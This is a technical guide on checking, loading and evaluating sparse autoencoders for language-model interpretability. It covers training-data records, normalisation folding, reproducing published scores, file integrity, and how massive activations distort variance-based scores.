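If users don't know what text an SAE was trained on, they may find no latent for a concept and conclude that the model doesn't represent it, when the training text may have contained too few examples. They also can't design a fair comparison between SAEs.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, July 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The paper studies whether SAEs still work after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. It says that the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were "trained on the Pile dataset", a public collection of text. Gupte et al. then trained new SAEs on the pruned model with text from the Pile, to hold the training data constant.

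The Gemma Scope paper gives a different source. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on text from "the same distribution as the pretraining text data for Gemma 1", which is not public. They did test the finished SAEs on parts of the Pile, but they warn in a footnote that the Pile differs from the training data.

So the control in the Gemma experiment fails. The original and retrained SAEs differ in their training text as well as in the model they were trained on, so a difference in their scores could come from either. Similar scores are hard to interpret too, since the two effects could cancel out. The mistake does not affect the comparison between a Gemma Scope SAE and a pruned copy of it, because both have the same training history. It does not affect the GPT-2 experiments either, since Gupte and colleagues report OpenWebText as the training text on both sides of the comparison.

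The paper doesn't explain where the claim about the Pile came from, but a Neuronpedia settings page is a plausible source. The page for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists `monology/pile-uncopyrighted` under "Dataset", next to the SAE's width and architecture. Neuronpedia's page for a single latent from the same SAE labels this dataset "Dataset (Dashboard)" and gives its size as 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. Neuronpedia runs this text through the SAE to find examples to display. The trainers' own paper is a better source for what text the SAE was trained on.

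### Token count, filtering and normalisation

The number of training tokens helps a user decide how much to infer from a latent that looks meaningless. One of dams2005's SAEs has 163,840 latents, with 64 active on each token, and was trained on about 20 million tokens. If the activity were spread evenly, each latent would have been active on about 7,800 tokens during training. In a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents and the same L0, trained on 8 billion tokens, each would have been active on about 3.9 million. An incoherent latent in the first SAE may only mean that training was too short, so it is weak evidence about whether the model has a clean direction for the concept.

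Comparing a token count with the other training details can also expose errors in the record. Kroonen AI reports 12,208 training steps with 4,096 activations each, or 50.0 million activations, which agrees with the card's total of about 50 million tokens.

The record should also list the tokens the trainers left out. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, they skipped the fixed tokens that introduce the user's message, because activations on those tokens have much larger norms. Someone who includes these tokens in a test may find a large error and wrongly conclude that the SAE doesn't fit the model.

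Incorrect normalisation causes a similar problem. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its input on some token should be 2.0. If the user divides the activations by 10 when the SAE expects them unscaled, the input falls to 0.2 (ignoring the bias) and the latent stays off, so the user may conclude that the latent's concept is absent. The mistake is harder to notice with a TopK SAE, because the number of active latents stays the same whatever the scale.

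The released Gemma Scope SAEs should be given raw activations, because their weights already include the scaling used in training. Gupte and colleagues write that these SAEs "operate on normalized activations", but this is true only of training. The suite from dams2005 includes SAEs marked `raw`, which take activations as they are, and SAEs marked `layernorm`, which need a normalisation step every time they run.

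### Code version, seed and licence

Which SAE a name refers to sometimes depends on the software. The sample code on the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* loads the "canonical" SAE at a layer, meaning the one with an average L0 closest to 100. A file in the SAELens code defines which one that is, so two researchers with different versions of SAELens could load different SAEs under the same name and mistake the difference for a failed replication. Using a full folder name such as `layer_12/width_16k/average_l0_82` avoids this.

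The random seed sets the SAE's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Without the seed, a user can't tell whether two similar SAEs come from independent runs, and may count their agreement as confirmation when they started from the same weights. But the seed is not always enough to repeat a run. Lieberum and colleagues let training jobs read from a shared, changing store of activations, so jobs that ran at different speeds did not all see the same data, or see it in the same order.

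An SAE's licence can also differ from its source model's, so checking only the model's licence is not enough. Qwen3.5-9B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the card for its *Qwen-Scope* SAEs prohibits using them to generate harmful content. The card for the widest Qwen3-30B SAEs lists a licence named "qwen" rather than Apache 2.0. Safety researchers who plan to steer a model towards harmful answers as a test should read these terms first.

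### Three records compared

The table fills in the record for three residual stream SAEs. The first is the layer 17 SAE for Gemma 3 4B IT, which suits a study of refusal. Its path on Neuronpedia ends in `layer_17_width_65k_l0_medium`, but this width is listed as "64k" on the card, so a name built from the card will not match the path. The second is `layer16.sae.pt` from the Qwen-Scope suite for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the third is `layer_15/width_163k/topk_64_raw` from dams2005.

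| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | dams2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Gemma 3 4B IT | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
| Model revision | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Layer numbering | From 0 | From 0 on the card, from 1 in the report | From 0 |
| Training text | Private pretraining text, then chats with public prompts | Private pretraining text | Two public datasets, Dolma v1_6-sample and Dolci-Instruct-SFT |
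| Token count | Not given | Not given | About 20 million |
| Tokens left out | Probably padding, start and end markers, as in the first suite | Activations with very large norms; no cutoff given | Padding |
| Normalisation by the user | None | None in the sample code | None |
| Training code | Tutorial notebook; no version given | No version given | Public repository; no version given |
| Seed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
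| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Restrictions on the card; a related card lists the "qwen" licence | None in the card's text |
| Publisher | Google | Alibaba's Qwen team | A Hugging Face user |
| Checksum on the card | None | None | None |

The individual's SAE has the most complete record of training text and token count, although it had far less training than the Gemma Scope SAEs. A thorough record makes an SAE easier to check but is weak evidence of its quality.

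Anyone can test the Google and Qwen SAEs on their own text, but outsiders can't retrain them exactly because the pretraining text is private. They also can't train a comparison SAE on the same text, which is the control that Gupte and colleagues wanted. Outsiders could partly rerun the Gemma Scope 2 training by starting from the released base-model SAE, generating new Gemma responses to the public prompts and repeating the chat fine-tuning. The result would still differ, since the original responses, their number and the seed are unknown. An outsider could reproduce dams2005's SAE much more closely, but would have to guess the seed and the model revision.

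Publishers could fill most of these gaps with a few extra lines. Liu and Han (2026) do this in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* for another tool, which uses independent component analysis to break activations into directions. They list the exact model and dataset revisions, the layer numbering, the normalisation, the package version and the sampling seed. They also state that they put a start marker before each document but left it out of the fitting data. The loading software reads the model's identity from a file stored with the tool, not from the model card, so a mistake on the card can't change what it loads.

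### Pinning, hashing and signing

Hugging Face, the website that hosts most released SAEs, stores each upload as a Git repository, where every change creates a commit, a saved version with its own ID. A download normally fetches the latest version, which may change. Google's repository for the Gemma 2 2B residual stream SAEs had 206 commits when someone saved a copy of the page, and the maintainers had deleted several folders named `canonical` after release. Passing the full commit ID as the `revision` argument to Hugging Face's download function ensures that everyone gets the same version. Using a fixed commit ID does not verify who made that version or whether it is any good.

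A hash identifies a file's contents. The SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Hugging Face displays this hash for large files. For example, the page for ghidav's *arithmetics-gemma-2b-act / 17.safetensors*, an 81.9 MB SAE file, shows a hash beginning `5cc160ed`. To check a downloaded copy, the user computes its hash with a command such as `sha256sum` and compares it with the one on the page.

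A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the reference copy, but not that the SAE is good. The reference hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, such as a paper or a colleague's older copy, because anyone who takes over the account can replace both the file and the hash. This is especially important for mirrors. GitCode, for example, hosts copies of the Qwen-Scope SAEs, and a user who downloads from there should compare hashes with Qwen's own repository.

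Hashes can also differ when the SAE is the same, because converting a file to another format changes its hash. After converting the Olmo SAEs for use with SAELens, dams2005 therefore compared the weights with the original checkpoints and found a maximum difference of 0.0.

An SAE's file format affects whether loading it can run harmful code on the user's computer. Qwen-Scope and Kroonen AI distribute `.pt` files, which PyTorch loads with Python's pickle system. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to load anything except tensors and a few other simple types, so it is safer to avoid older versions. The safetensors format, which dams2005 uses, stores only a description of each array and its raw numbers, so loading it cannot run code. It does not protect against wrong weights, or against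 scripts that come with the SAE, such as the demo program `app.py` in Qwen-Scope.

A digital signature links files to their publisher. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing machine learning models. It hashes every file in a folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signer can use a private key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log. A valid signature shows that the holder of that key or account signed these exact files, but not that the training record is accurate or that the SAE works. Users also need to know whose signature to expect, since anyone can sign a file with their own account.

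The cards for the three SAEs in the table do not mention a signature, so in practice users have to rely on the account that uploaded the files. Hugging Face marks some commits as "verified", but this refers to the commit's signature and does not mean that anyone has reviewed the weights. The publisher's identity matters because people can tamper with a distributed SAE, as researchers reported in October 2026. It is safest to follow the link from the publisher's own paper or website, because a search by name can also turn up copies. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues list all ten official repositories on one landing page, and each address begins with `google/`.

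## Loading an SAE and reproducing its published scores

An SAE with the right files and a complete record can still give wrong results if the user runs it on the wrong vectors. Few such mistakes raise an error, so the best check is to measure L0, FVU and delta loss on text like the publisher's and compare them with the published figures. A large mismatch usually means the setup is wrong, but an SAE that reproduces good published scores can still have serious faults.

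### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training and running SAEs. It can load an SAE by name from a built-in registry, from a Hugging Face repository in SAELens format, or from disk. Users can write custom loaders for SAEs from other libraries. A loaded SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it accepts activations from any source. Its main functions are `encode` and `decode`. Its `cfg.metadata` field can list the source model, the hook point and the context size. Users should compare these with the publisher's record before running anything.

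SAELens works most closely with TransformerLens, a library that gives every site in a model a standard name. The SAELens *Usage Guide* describes two wrappers that run a language model with SAEs attached. `HookedSAETransformer` covers models that TransformerLens supports natively, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Gemma 3 needs `SAETransformerBridge`, which is in beta and requires TransformerLens version 3.

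Neuronpedia supplies figures and examples to compare with, but its coverage varies. It has full sets of scores for the first Gemma Scope. The page for one of the newer SAEs, *gemma-3-4b · 17-gemmascope-2-res-16k*, has the path of the weights and a tool for running the SAE on new text, but no scores. In June 2026, the site had latent dashboards for *Qwen-Scope* but no live inference, so users could not try their own text there.

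### The procedure

1. Load the exact source model. In TransformerLens, use `from_pretrained_no_processing`. The ordinary `from_pretrained` function rewrites some weights to make analysis easier, which can change the activations, and most SAEs expect the unchanged ones.
2. Record activations at the SAE's site. The hook name `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` means the residual stream after layer 12, counting from 0. In Hugging Face's Transformers library the same vector is the output of the module `layers[12]`.
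3. Apply whatever preprocessing the SAE expects. For many released SAEs this is none.
4. Encode and decode the activations, leave out special tokens, and compute L0 and FVU.
5. Run the model again with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and compute delta loss.
6. Compare all three scores with the publisher's.

Step 4 takes a few lines of code, where `acts` holds the activations and `special_ids` lists the padding, start and end tokens:

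```python
keep = ~torch.isin(tokens, special_ids)
x = acts[keep].float()
f = sae.encode(x)
x_hat = sae.decode(f)
l0 = (f > 0).sum(-1).float().mean()
fvu = (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum() / (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()
```

The data for a full test won't fit in memory, so a real script accumulates the sums over many batches and uses the mean activation of the whole sample.

The Gemma Scope 2 evaluation is a good standard to copy. McDougall and colleagues computed every score on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens) drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They masked padding, start and end tokens when averaging. Outsiders can't get that text, so they have to use a public substitute and expect small differences in the scores.

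Sequence length also affects the scores. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. For residual stream SAEs, it then keeps rising before levelling off. Short sequences contain a larger share of early tokens, so they make an SAE look slightly better.

### A set of scores to reproduce

The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, is a convenient first test because Neuronpedia lists its scores in detail:

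| Score | Published value |
|---|---|
| L0 | 80.47 |
| Explained variance | 0.75, so FVU is 0.25 |
| Prediction loss without and with the SAE | 2.94 and 3.05, so delta loss is 0.11 |
| Average length of the activation | 149 |
| Average length of the reconstruction | 138 |
| Mean squared error | 1.54 |

These figures come from running the language model in bfloat16 (a 16-bit number format) on 128-token sequences from the Pile. Google's folder name for this SAE, `average_l0_82`, gives an average L0 of 82, which was measured on different text and is about 2% away from the L0 here. A difference of a few percent is therefore normal, but a factor of two needs an explanation.

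The mean squared error can reveal a mistake in the FVU calculation. If the 1.54 is an average over the 2,304 numbers in each activation, the total squared error per token is about 3,550. Dividing that by the squared length of the activation, 149², gives 0.16. FVU divides by the variance around the mean activation, which is smaller, so it comes to 0.25. Someone who forgets to subtract the mean will report 0.16 and think the SAE works better than its publisher found.

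The main published score to reproduce for the layer 17 SAE of Gemma 3 4B IT is the L0 in its `config.json`. A team can reproduce the Gemma 2 scores first and then switch to Gemma 3 with the same code, because `SAETransformerBridge` supports both. The test text for the Gemma 3 SAE should be conversations like those in its fine-tuning data.

### Folding the normalisation constant into the SAE

When Lieberum and colleagues divided activations by a constant c during training, they chose c to make the average squared length 1. They also subtracted the decoder bias before encoding. During training, their SAEs therefore computed:

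f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/c − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = c(W_dec f + b_dec)

Here x is the raw activation. To remove the division, call the input to JumpReLU z and multiply it by c:

cz = W_enc x + c(b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

The encoder weights now apply directly to x. JumpReLU lets z through when z > θ, which is the same condition as cz > cθ, so multiplying both the input and the threshold by c multiplies the output by c:

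JumpReLU_cθ(cz) = c · JumpReLU_θ(z) = cf

If f′ stands for cf, the decoder becomes x̂ = W_dec f′ + c b_dec. The folded SAE thus has these parameters:

W_enc′ = W_enc

W_dec′ = W_dec

b_enc′ = c(b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

b_dec′ = c b_dec

θ′ = cθ

Folding leaves the encoder and decoder weights unchanged. It multiplies both biases and the thresholds by c, and the encoder bias also absorbs the subtraction of the decoder bias. The same latents are active and the reconstruction is identical, but every latent's value is multiplied by c. Any detection cutoff chosen on the unfolded SAE therefore also needs to be multiplied by c.

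Suppose c = 50 and b_dec = 0, and take two latents with encoder directions of length 1, a bias of −0.05 and a threshold of 0.1. After folding, the bias is −2.5 and the threshold is 5. On some token, the normalised activation has a dot product of 0.4 with the first latent's encoder direction, whose concept is present, and 0.02 with the second's, whose concept is absent. The table gives the input to JumpReLU in each case:

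| SAE and activations | Threshold | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded, normalised (correct) | 0.1 | 0.35, active | −0.03, off |
| Folded, raw (correct) | 5 | 17.5, active | −1.5, off |
| Unfolded, raw | 0.1 | 19.95, active | 0.95, active |
| Folded, normalised | 5 | −2.1, off | −2.48, off |

When an unfolded SAE receives raw activations, its bias and threshold are too small to matter, so almost any latent with a positive dot product becomes active. The normalised dot product needs to exceed only 0.003 instead of 0.15. About 44% of random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would pass that test, so an SAE with 16,384 latents could have an L0 of around 7,000 instead of 80.

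With normalised activations in a folded SAE, the dot product would have to exceed 7.5 for a latent to activate, which is impossible because both vectors have a length of about 1. L0 therefore falls towards zero, and the SAE outputs little more than its decoder bias. Any latents that remain active have a bias that exceeds their threshold on its own, so they are active on nearly every token.

A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so the user should instead compare FVU with and without the division by c, using activations on the same scale as the reconstruction.

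The word "normalised" in a model card isn't enough to determine c, because conventions differ. Lieberum and colleagues scale activations to an average length of about 1, and contrast this with an Anthropic convention that makes the average length √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, √n is 48. If the average raw length is 149, c is roughly 149 under Lieberum and colleagues' convention and 3.1 under Anthropic's.

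Both Gemma Scope suites are already folded. For other SAEs, a scaling factor saved beside the weights suggests that the SAE is unfolded. According to a copy of the SAELens changelog at Safety CLI, SAELens added a feature that saves the estimated scaling factor with training checkpoints and removes it on folding. If the files give no clue, the user can try several values of c and keep the one that reproduces the published L0 and FVU.

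### Other common errors

It can be hard to notice that an SAE is running on the wrong layer, because neighbouring layers have similar residual streams and the scores may be poor but not obviously wrong. The hook name can also be misleading, as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` in Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 suite means the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7. Comparing the SAE's FVU on the supposed layer and the layers just before and after it usually identifies the right one, which should have the lowest FVU.

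For attention and MLP SAEs, the more likely mistake is reading activations from the wrong side of a normalisation step. Gemma 2 normalises activations at the start and end of each sublayer. The MLP SAEs in the first Gemma Scope take as input the vector after the final normalisation. In Transformers, that vector is the output of `post_feedforward_layernorm`, whereas a hook on the output of `mlp` records activations before that normalisation.

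The transcoders in the first Gemma Scope are an exception to the advice against processing the model's weights. Before training them, Lieberum and colleagues moved the learned scale of the pre-MLP normalisation into the MLP's weights. Users have to do the same, and in TransformerLens the option `fold_ln=True` does this. TransformerLens's other two default changes, which centre some of the weights, have to stay off for Gemma 2.

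Start-of-text tokens can badly distort the averages. Suppose ordinary tokens have a variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.25, and the activation on the start token has a squared length of 1,000. In a 128-token sequence, an SAE that misses the start token entirely would get an FVU of about 0.92, while one that reconstructs it perfectly would get about 0.03, both far from the 0.25 for ordinary tokens. The start token should be left out of the averages but kept in the model's input, because removing it from the input changes the activations on later tokens. Later tokens also attend to the start token, so when splicing in the SAE to measure delta loss, it is safer to keep that token's original activation and note this beside the result.

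An instruction-tuned model also needs its own chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Without it, the activations differ from those the SAE was trained on. The template adds a start token, and the tokenizer may then add a second one. Printing the first few token IDs shows whether the template is missing or the start token is duplicated.

Lower precision is rarely the reason scores fail to reproduce, though it is often suspected. Lieberum and colleagues compared 32-bit and bfloat16 versions of both the SAE and the language model, and found a negligible difference in delta loss at a given L0. Latents near their thresholds can still switch on or off. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so an input of 5.01 rounds down to 5 and a latent with a threshold of 5 stays off. This matters for a monitor that depends on one latent, but it can't explain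 a doubled FVU. Training is more sensitive to precision, and Decode Research warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| L0 in the thousands | Raw activations in an unfolded SAE | Divide the activations by c |
| L0 near zero, and almost the same reconstruction on every token | Normalised activations in a folded SAE | Use raw activations and compare their average length with the published one |
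| Plausible L0 but high FVU | Layer off by one | Try the layers before and after |
| FVU near or above 1 on an MLP or attention SAE | Activations from the wrong side of a normalisation step | Read the vector on both sides and compare FVU |
| Poor scores only in TransformerLens | Default weight processing | Reload the model without processing |
| FVU changes sharply with sequence length | Start tokens in the average | Plot the error by position |
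| Good scores on plain text, poor ones on chats | Wrong chat template or a second start token | Print the token IDs |
| A few latents switch on or off between runs | Lower precision | Repeat one batch in 32-bit |
| FVU better than published | Mean not subtracted, or shorter sequences | Check the formula and match the length |
| Delta loss of exactly zero | The SAE's error term is on | Set `use_error_term` to false |

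The last row refers to a SAELens option that adds the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. It lets researchers read or edit latents without otherwise disturbing the model, but it makes the spliced activation equal to the original when no latents are edited.

If the scores still disagree, checking a single latent can help locate the fault. Neuronpedia shows the latent's value on each token of its example texts, so a user can run one of these texts locally and compare the values. If they differ by the same factor on every token, the cause is probably scaling. For Gemma 3 4B IT, Neuronpedia took its examples from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, drawn from the same two chat datasets as the SAE's training prompts.

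### Changes in the software

Code that once loaded an SAE correctly may stop working after a library update. Before version 6 of SAELens, `SAE.from_pretrained()` returned the SAE, a configuration dictionary and a tensor of latent frequencies. Version 6, released on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens* release listing, changed it to return only the SAE. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for the Gemma 3 4B IT suite, still showed the three-value form in August 2026.

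That form should still run. The developers of SAELens write in their migration guide that it "should still continue to work" but gives a deprecation warning. But besides its wrong layer number, the card's example has a doubtful release name, `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`. The name in SAELens' own guide is `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`, and this is the safer choice because SAELens looks names up in its own registry. A call in the current form is:

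```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res",
    "layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium",
)
```

Other old forms of the call are still in use. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* puts `[0]` after the call to select the first of the three values. The migration guide does not mention that form, so it is best to delete the `[0]`. HuggingAnalist, in *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*, passes a `subfolder` argument where the current guide uses `sae_id`. A separate function also returns the configuration, but SAELens' documentation gives it two names, `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in the migration guide and `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in the training guide. If one fails, it is worth trying the other.

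SAELens updates can also change an SAE's output even when the code that loads it stays the same. Version 6.12.3, from 26 September 2025, includes a fix to "properly convert old SAELens TopK SAEs on load", according to the release notes. Anyone who ran an old TopK SAE on an earlier version 6 release should repeat the test. An earlier update corrected the width listed for some Llama Scope SAEs. The SAELens version is therefore worth recording next to every score.

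Version 6 changed the training defaults, which affects people who train an SAE for comparison. It raised the JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. The Gemma Scope suites used 0.001 for both, so a replication has to set them explicitly. It also has to normalise the activations in the same way, because both values depend on scale. The update also removed several options, including different ways to initialise the decoder, so the library can no longer run some older configuration files.

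A model card may list an SAE as BatchTopK while its configuration file lists it as JumpReLU, because Decode Research designed SAELens to save BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, so whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens. For example, with k = 1 and a batch of two tokens, BatchTopK keeps two values. If the first token has values of 0.9 and 0.8 and the second has nothing above 0.3, the first token keeps both of its values. If the second token has values of 2.0 and 1.5 instead, the first keeps none.

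This would be unacceptable in a safety monitor, because the same prompt could trigger an alarm or not depending on what else the model was processing. A fixed threshold, such as 0.7, gives the same result for the first token in a batch of any size, but the average number of active latents is no longer exactly k. The average should be close to k on text like the training data and can drift on other text, so a small gap between the card's k and the measured L0 does not indicate a loading error.

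## Measuring reconstruction, and what a good score can hide

An SAE that reproduces its published scores may still poorly describe the activations a safety researcher cares about. FVU and delta loss are averages, so rare or faint concepts contribute little to either.

### What FVU and delta loss each miss

FVU weights each direction by its variance. If a refusal direction carries 0.1% of the variance at some layer, an SAE that drops it has an FVU only 0.001 higher than one that reconstructs it perfectly. Errors of the same size can also affect the model's predictions differently. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors raise the model's loss more than random errors of the same size. In later work, the gap disappeared when the comparison errors pointed along the difference between two real activations.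 The model is probably more sensitive along directions that its activations use.

Delta loss captures such effects, but it averages them over every prediction in the test text. Suppose a refusal begins at one token in 2,000, and the SAE raises the loss there by 4 nats, which makes the correct token 55 times less likely. The average rises by only 0.002, which is too small to notice next to the delta loss of 0.11 for the layer 12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B. Delta loss also can't detect when the SAE drops information that the model holds but doesn't use to predict the test text.

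Users therefore need to measure both scores on the kind of text they intend to use the autoencoder on. For a study of refusal in Gemma 3 4B IT, they would use conversations with harmful and harmless requests, and score the first few tokens of each answer separately.

FVU and prediction loss can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on whitened activations, which are rescaled to even out the variance across directions. These SAEs had a higher FVU than the standard ones (0.00096 against 0.00040), but the model's prediction loss was lower with their reconstructions spliced in (2.465 against 2.505). The standard SAEs had the better FVU despite the higher loss because almost all the variance in this model's activations is in a single direction.

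### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activation values are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and found some that were 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline. They stay nearly constant whatever the input, so they work like bias terms. They also cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks.

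Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise and disappear. One or two early sublayers add them to the residual stream, the middle layers barely change them, and a few sublayers near the end cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the MLPs of layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0) as the source. Delisle and Tan found the same two MLPs by a different method. When they removed the massive direction from the output of layer 3's MLP, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 10.11.

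The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions, so the massive part of an activation points in nearly the same direction each time. Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so a few such tokens can supply most of it. For example, suppose ordinary content has a total variance of 1, and along one further direction, one token in 100 has a value of 100 and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, which is 99% of the total.

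The first principal component is the direction with the most variance. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, it carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The share depends on the layer. In EleutherAI's research model Pythia-1.4B, it was about 93% in the middle and 11% at the final layer.

Leaving start tokens out of the averages fixes the problem in some models only. The table gives Delisle and Tan's figures for the dominant direction's share of variance, which they recomputed for each set of tokens:

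| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

### How one direction distorts FVU

Delisle and Tan call everything outside the dominant direction the content, and content FVU is the unexplained fraction of its variance. Its relation to ordinary FVU follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let v be a vector of length 1 along the dominant direction, e = x − x̂ the SAE's error, and e⊥ the part of e at right angles to v. Then:

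E‖e‖² = E(v·e)² + E‖e⊥‖²

Let V be the total variance and w the dominant direction's share of it. The variance is wV along v and (1 − w)V everywhere else, so the two unexplained fractions are:

FVU_v = E(v·e)² / (wV)

content FVU = E‖e⊥‖² / ((1 − w)V)

Dividing the first equation by V gives:

FVU = w × FVU_v + (1 − w) × content FVU

Training penalises squared error, so an SAE normally learns to reconstruct such a large direction almost perfectly. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves:

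content FVU ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along v was less than 0.3% of the total error, and this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

Their most extreme case was the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where w, the share of variance along the dominant direction, is 99.888%. The SAEs had an FVU of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96% of the variance. Out of every 100,000 units of variance, 112 lie outside the dominant direction. The SAEs leave 37 units unexplained, and nearly all of these are among the 112. Content FVU is therefore about 37/112, or 33%, which is about 890 times the reported figure. An SAE that copied the dominant direction and output the mean for everything else would explain 99.89% of the variance without learning any content.

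Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had an FVU of 0.067, about 180 times that of the Qwen SAEs, but a lower delta loss (0.080 against 0.115) and a lower content FVU (0.22 against 0.33). Delta losses from different models are only roughly comparable, but these give no reason to think the Qwen SAEs are 180 times better, as the FVUs alone might suggest.

Content FVU takes a few more lines of code than FVU, where `x` and `x_hat` hold the activations and reconstructions for the tokens the user has kept:

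```python
xc = (x - x.mean(0)).double()
e = (x - x_hat).double()
v = torch.linalg.svd(xc, full_matrices=False).Vh[0]
w = (xc @ v).pow(2).sum() / xc.pow(2).sum()
e_perp = e - (e @ v)[:, None] * v
x_perp = xc - (xc @ v)[:, None] * v
content_fvu = e_perp.pow(2).sum() / x_perp.pow(2).sum()
```

The conversion to 64-bit numbers matters because the content may be a thousandth of the total. A full test should find v on one sample and compute the score on another, as Delisle and Tan did.

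### Measurements of released suites

Delisle and Tan also tested SAEs from public suites on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ratio in the table is content FVU divided by total FVU:

| Suite | SAEs tested | Median ratio | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 24, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12, on Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Llama Scope | 6, on Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
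| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6, on Qwen3-8B-Base | 98.8 | 0.25 to 243 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme norms | The same 6 | About 1.03 | 0.21 to 0.34 |

A median can hide differences between layers. The ratio for Gemma Scope was about 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. For the 16K SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of about 82, content FVU was only modestly higher than total FVU, at 0.26 compared with 0.21. The Gemma Scope 2 figures are only for the 1B model, so a team working on Gemma 3 4B IT would need to measure its own.

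Preprocessing explains most of the differences between suites. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan left out the start and end tokens, as the trainers had. These tokens have most of the massive activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs take activations that the user has centred and scaled to a fixed length, token by token, so massive activations end up the same length as the rest. When Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs in the original activation space, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

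The scaling in Gemma Scope 2 has no such effect, because McDougall and colleagues used a single constant at each site, which changes every variance by the same factor and leaves each direction's share unchanged. Delisle and Tan dropped the special tokens for this suite too. By their formula, a ratio of 2.1 means one direction still carries about half the variance on the remaining tokens.

Total FVU also depends heavily on the length of the test sequences. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU was 0.024 on 128-token sequences and 0.119 on 2,049-token sequences. Content FVU changed only from 0.194 to 0.178, so it is better for comparing SAEs whose publishers used different sequence lengths.

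### Why 98.8 is not a verdict on Qwen-Scope

The Qwen team left extreme-norm activations out of training, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them, but a test on all tokens includes them. The team did not state its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, and the ratios fell from 92–220 to about 1.03. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs lowered the ratio from 4 to about 1.09, but the highest removed no tokens.

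On the remaining tokens, content FVU was in the same range as in the Gemma and Llama suites. This comparison covers only six of the more than 500 SAEs in Qwen-Scope, and it isn't a basis for ranking the suites because the models differ.

A control experiment supports this reading. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs after removing activations with very large norms. Measured over all tokens, these SAEs had an FVU of 3.53, against 0.0043 for standard SAEs. On ordinary tokens, their content FVU was slightly better than the standard one (0.134 against 0.136). Filtering the training data can therefore produce a very high FVU over all tokens without harming the SAE's reconstruction of ordinary ones.

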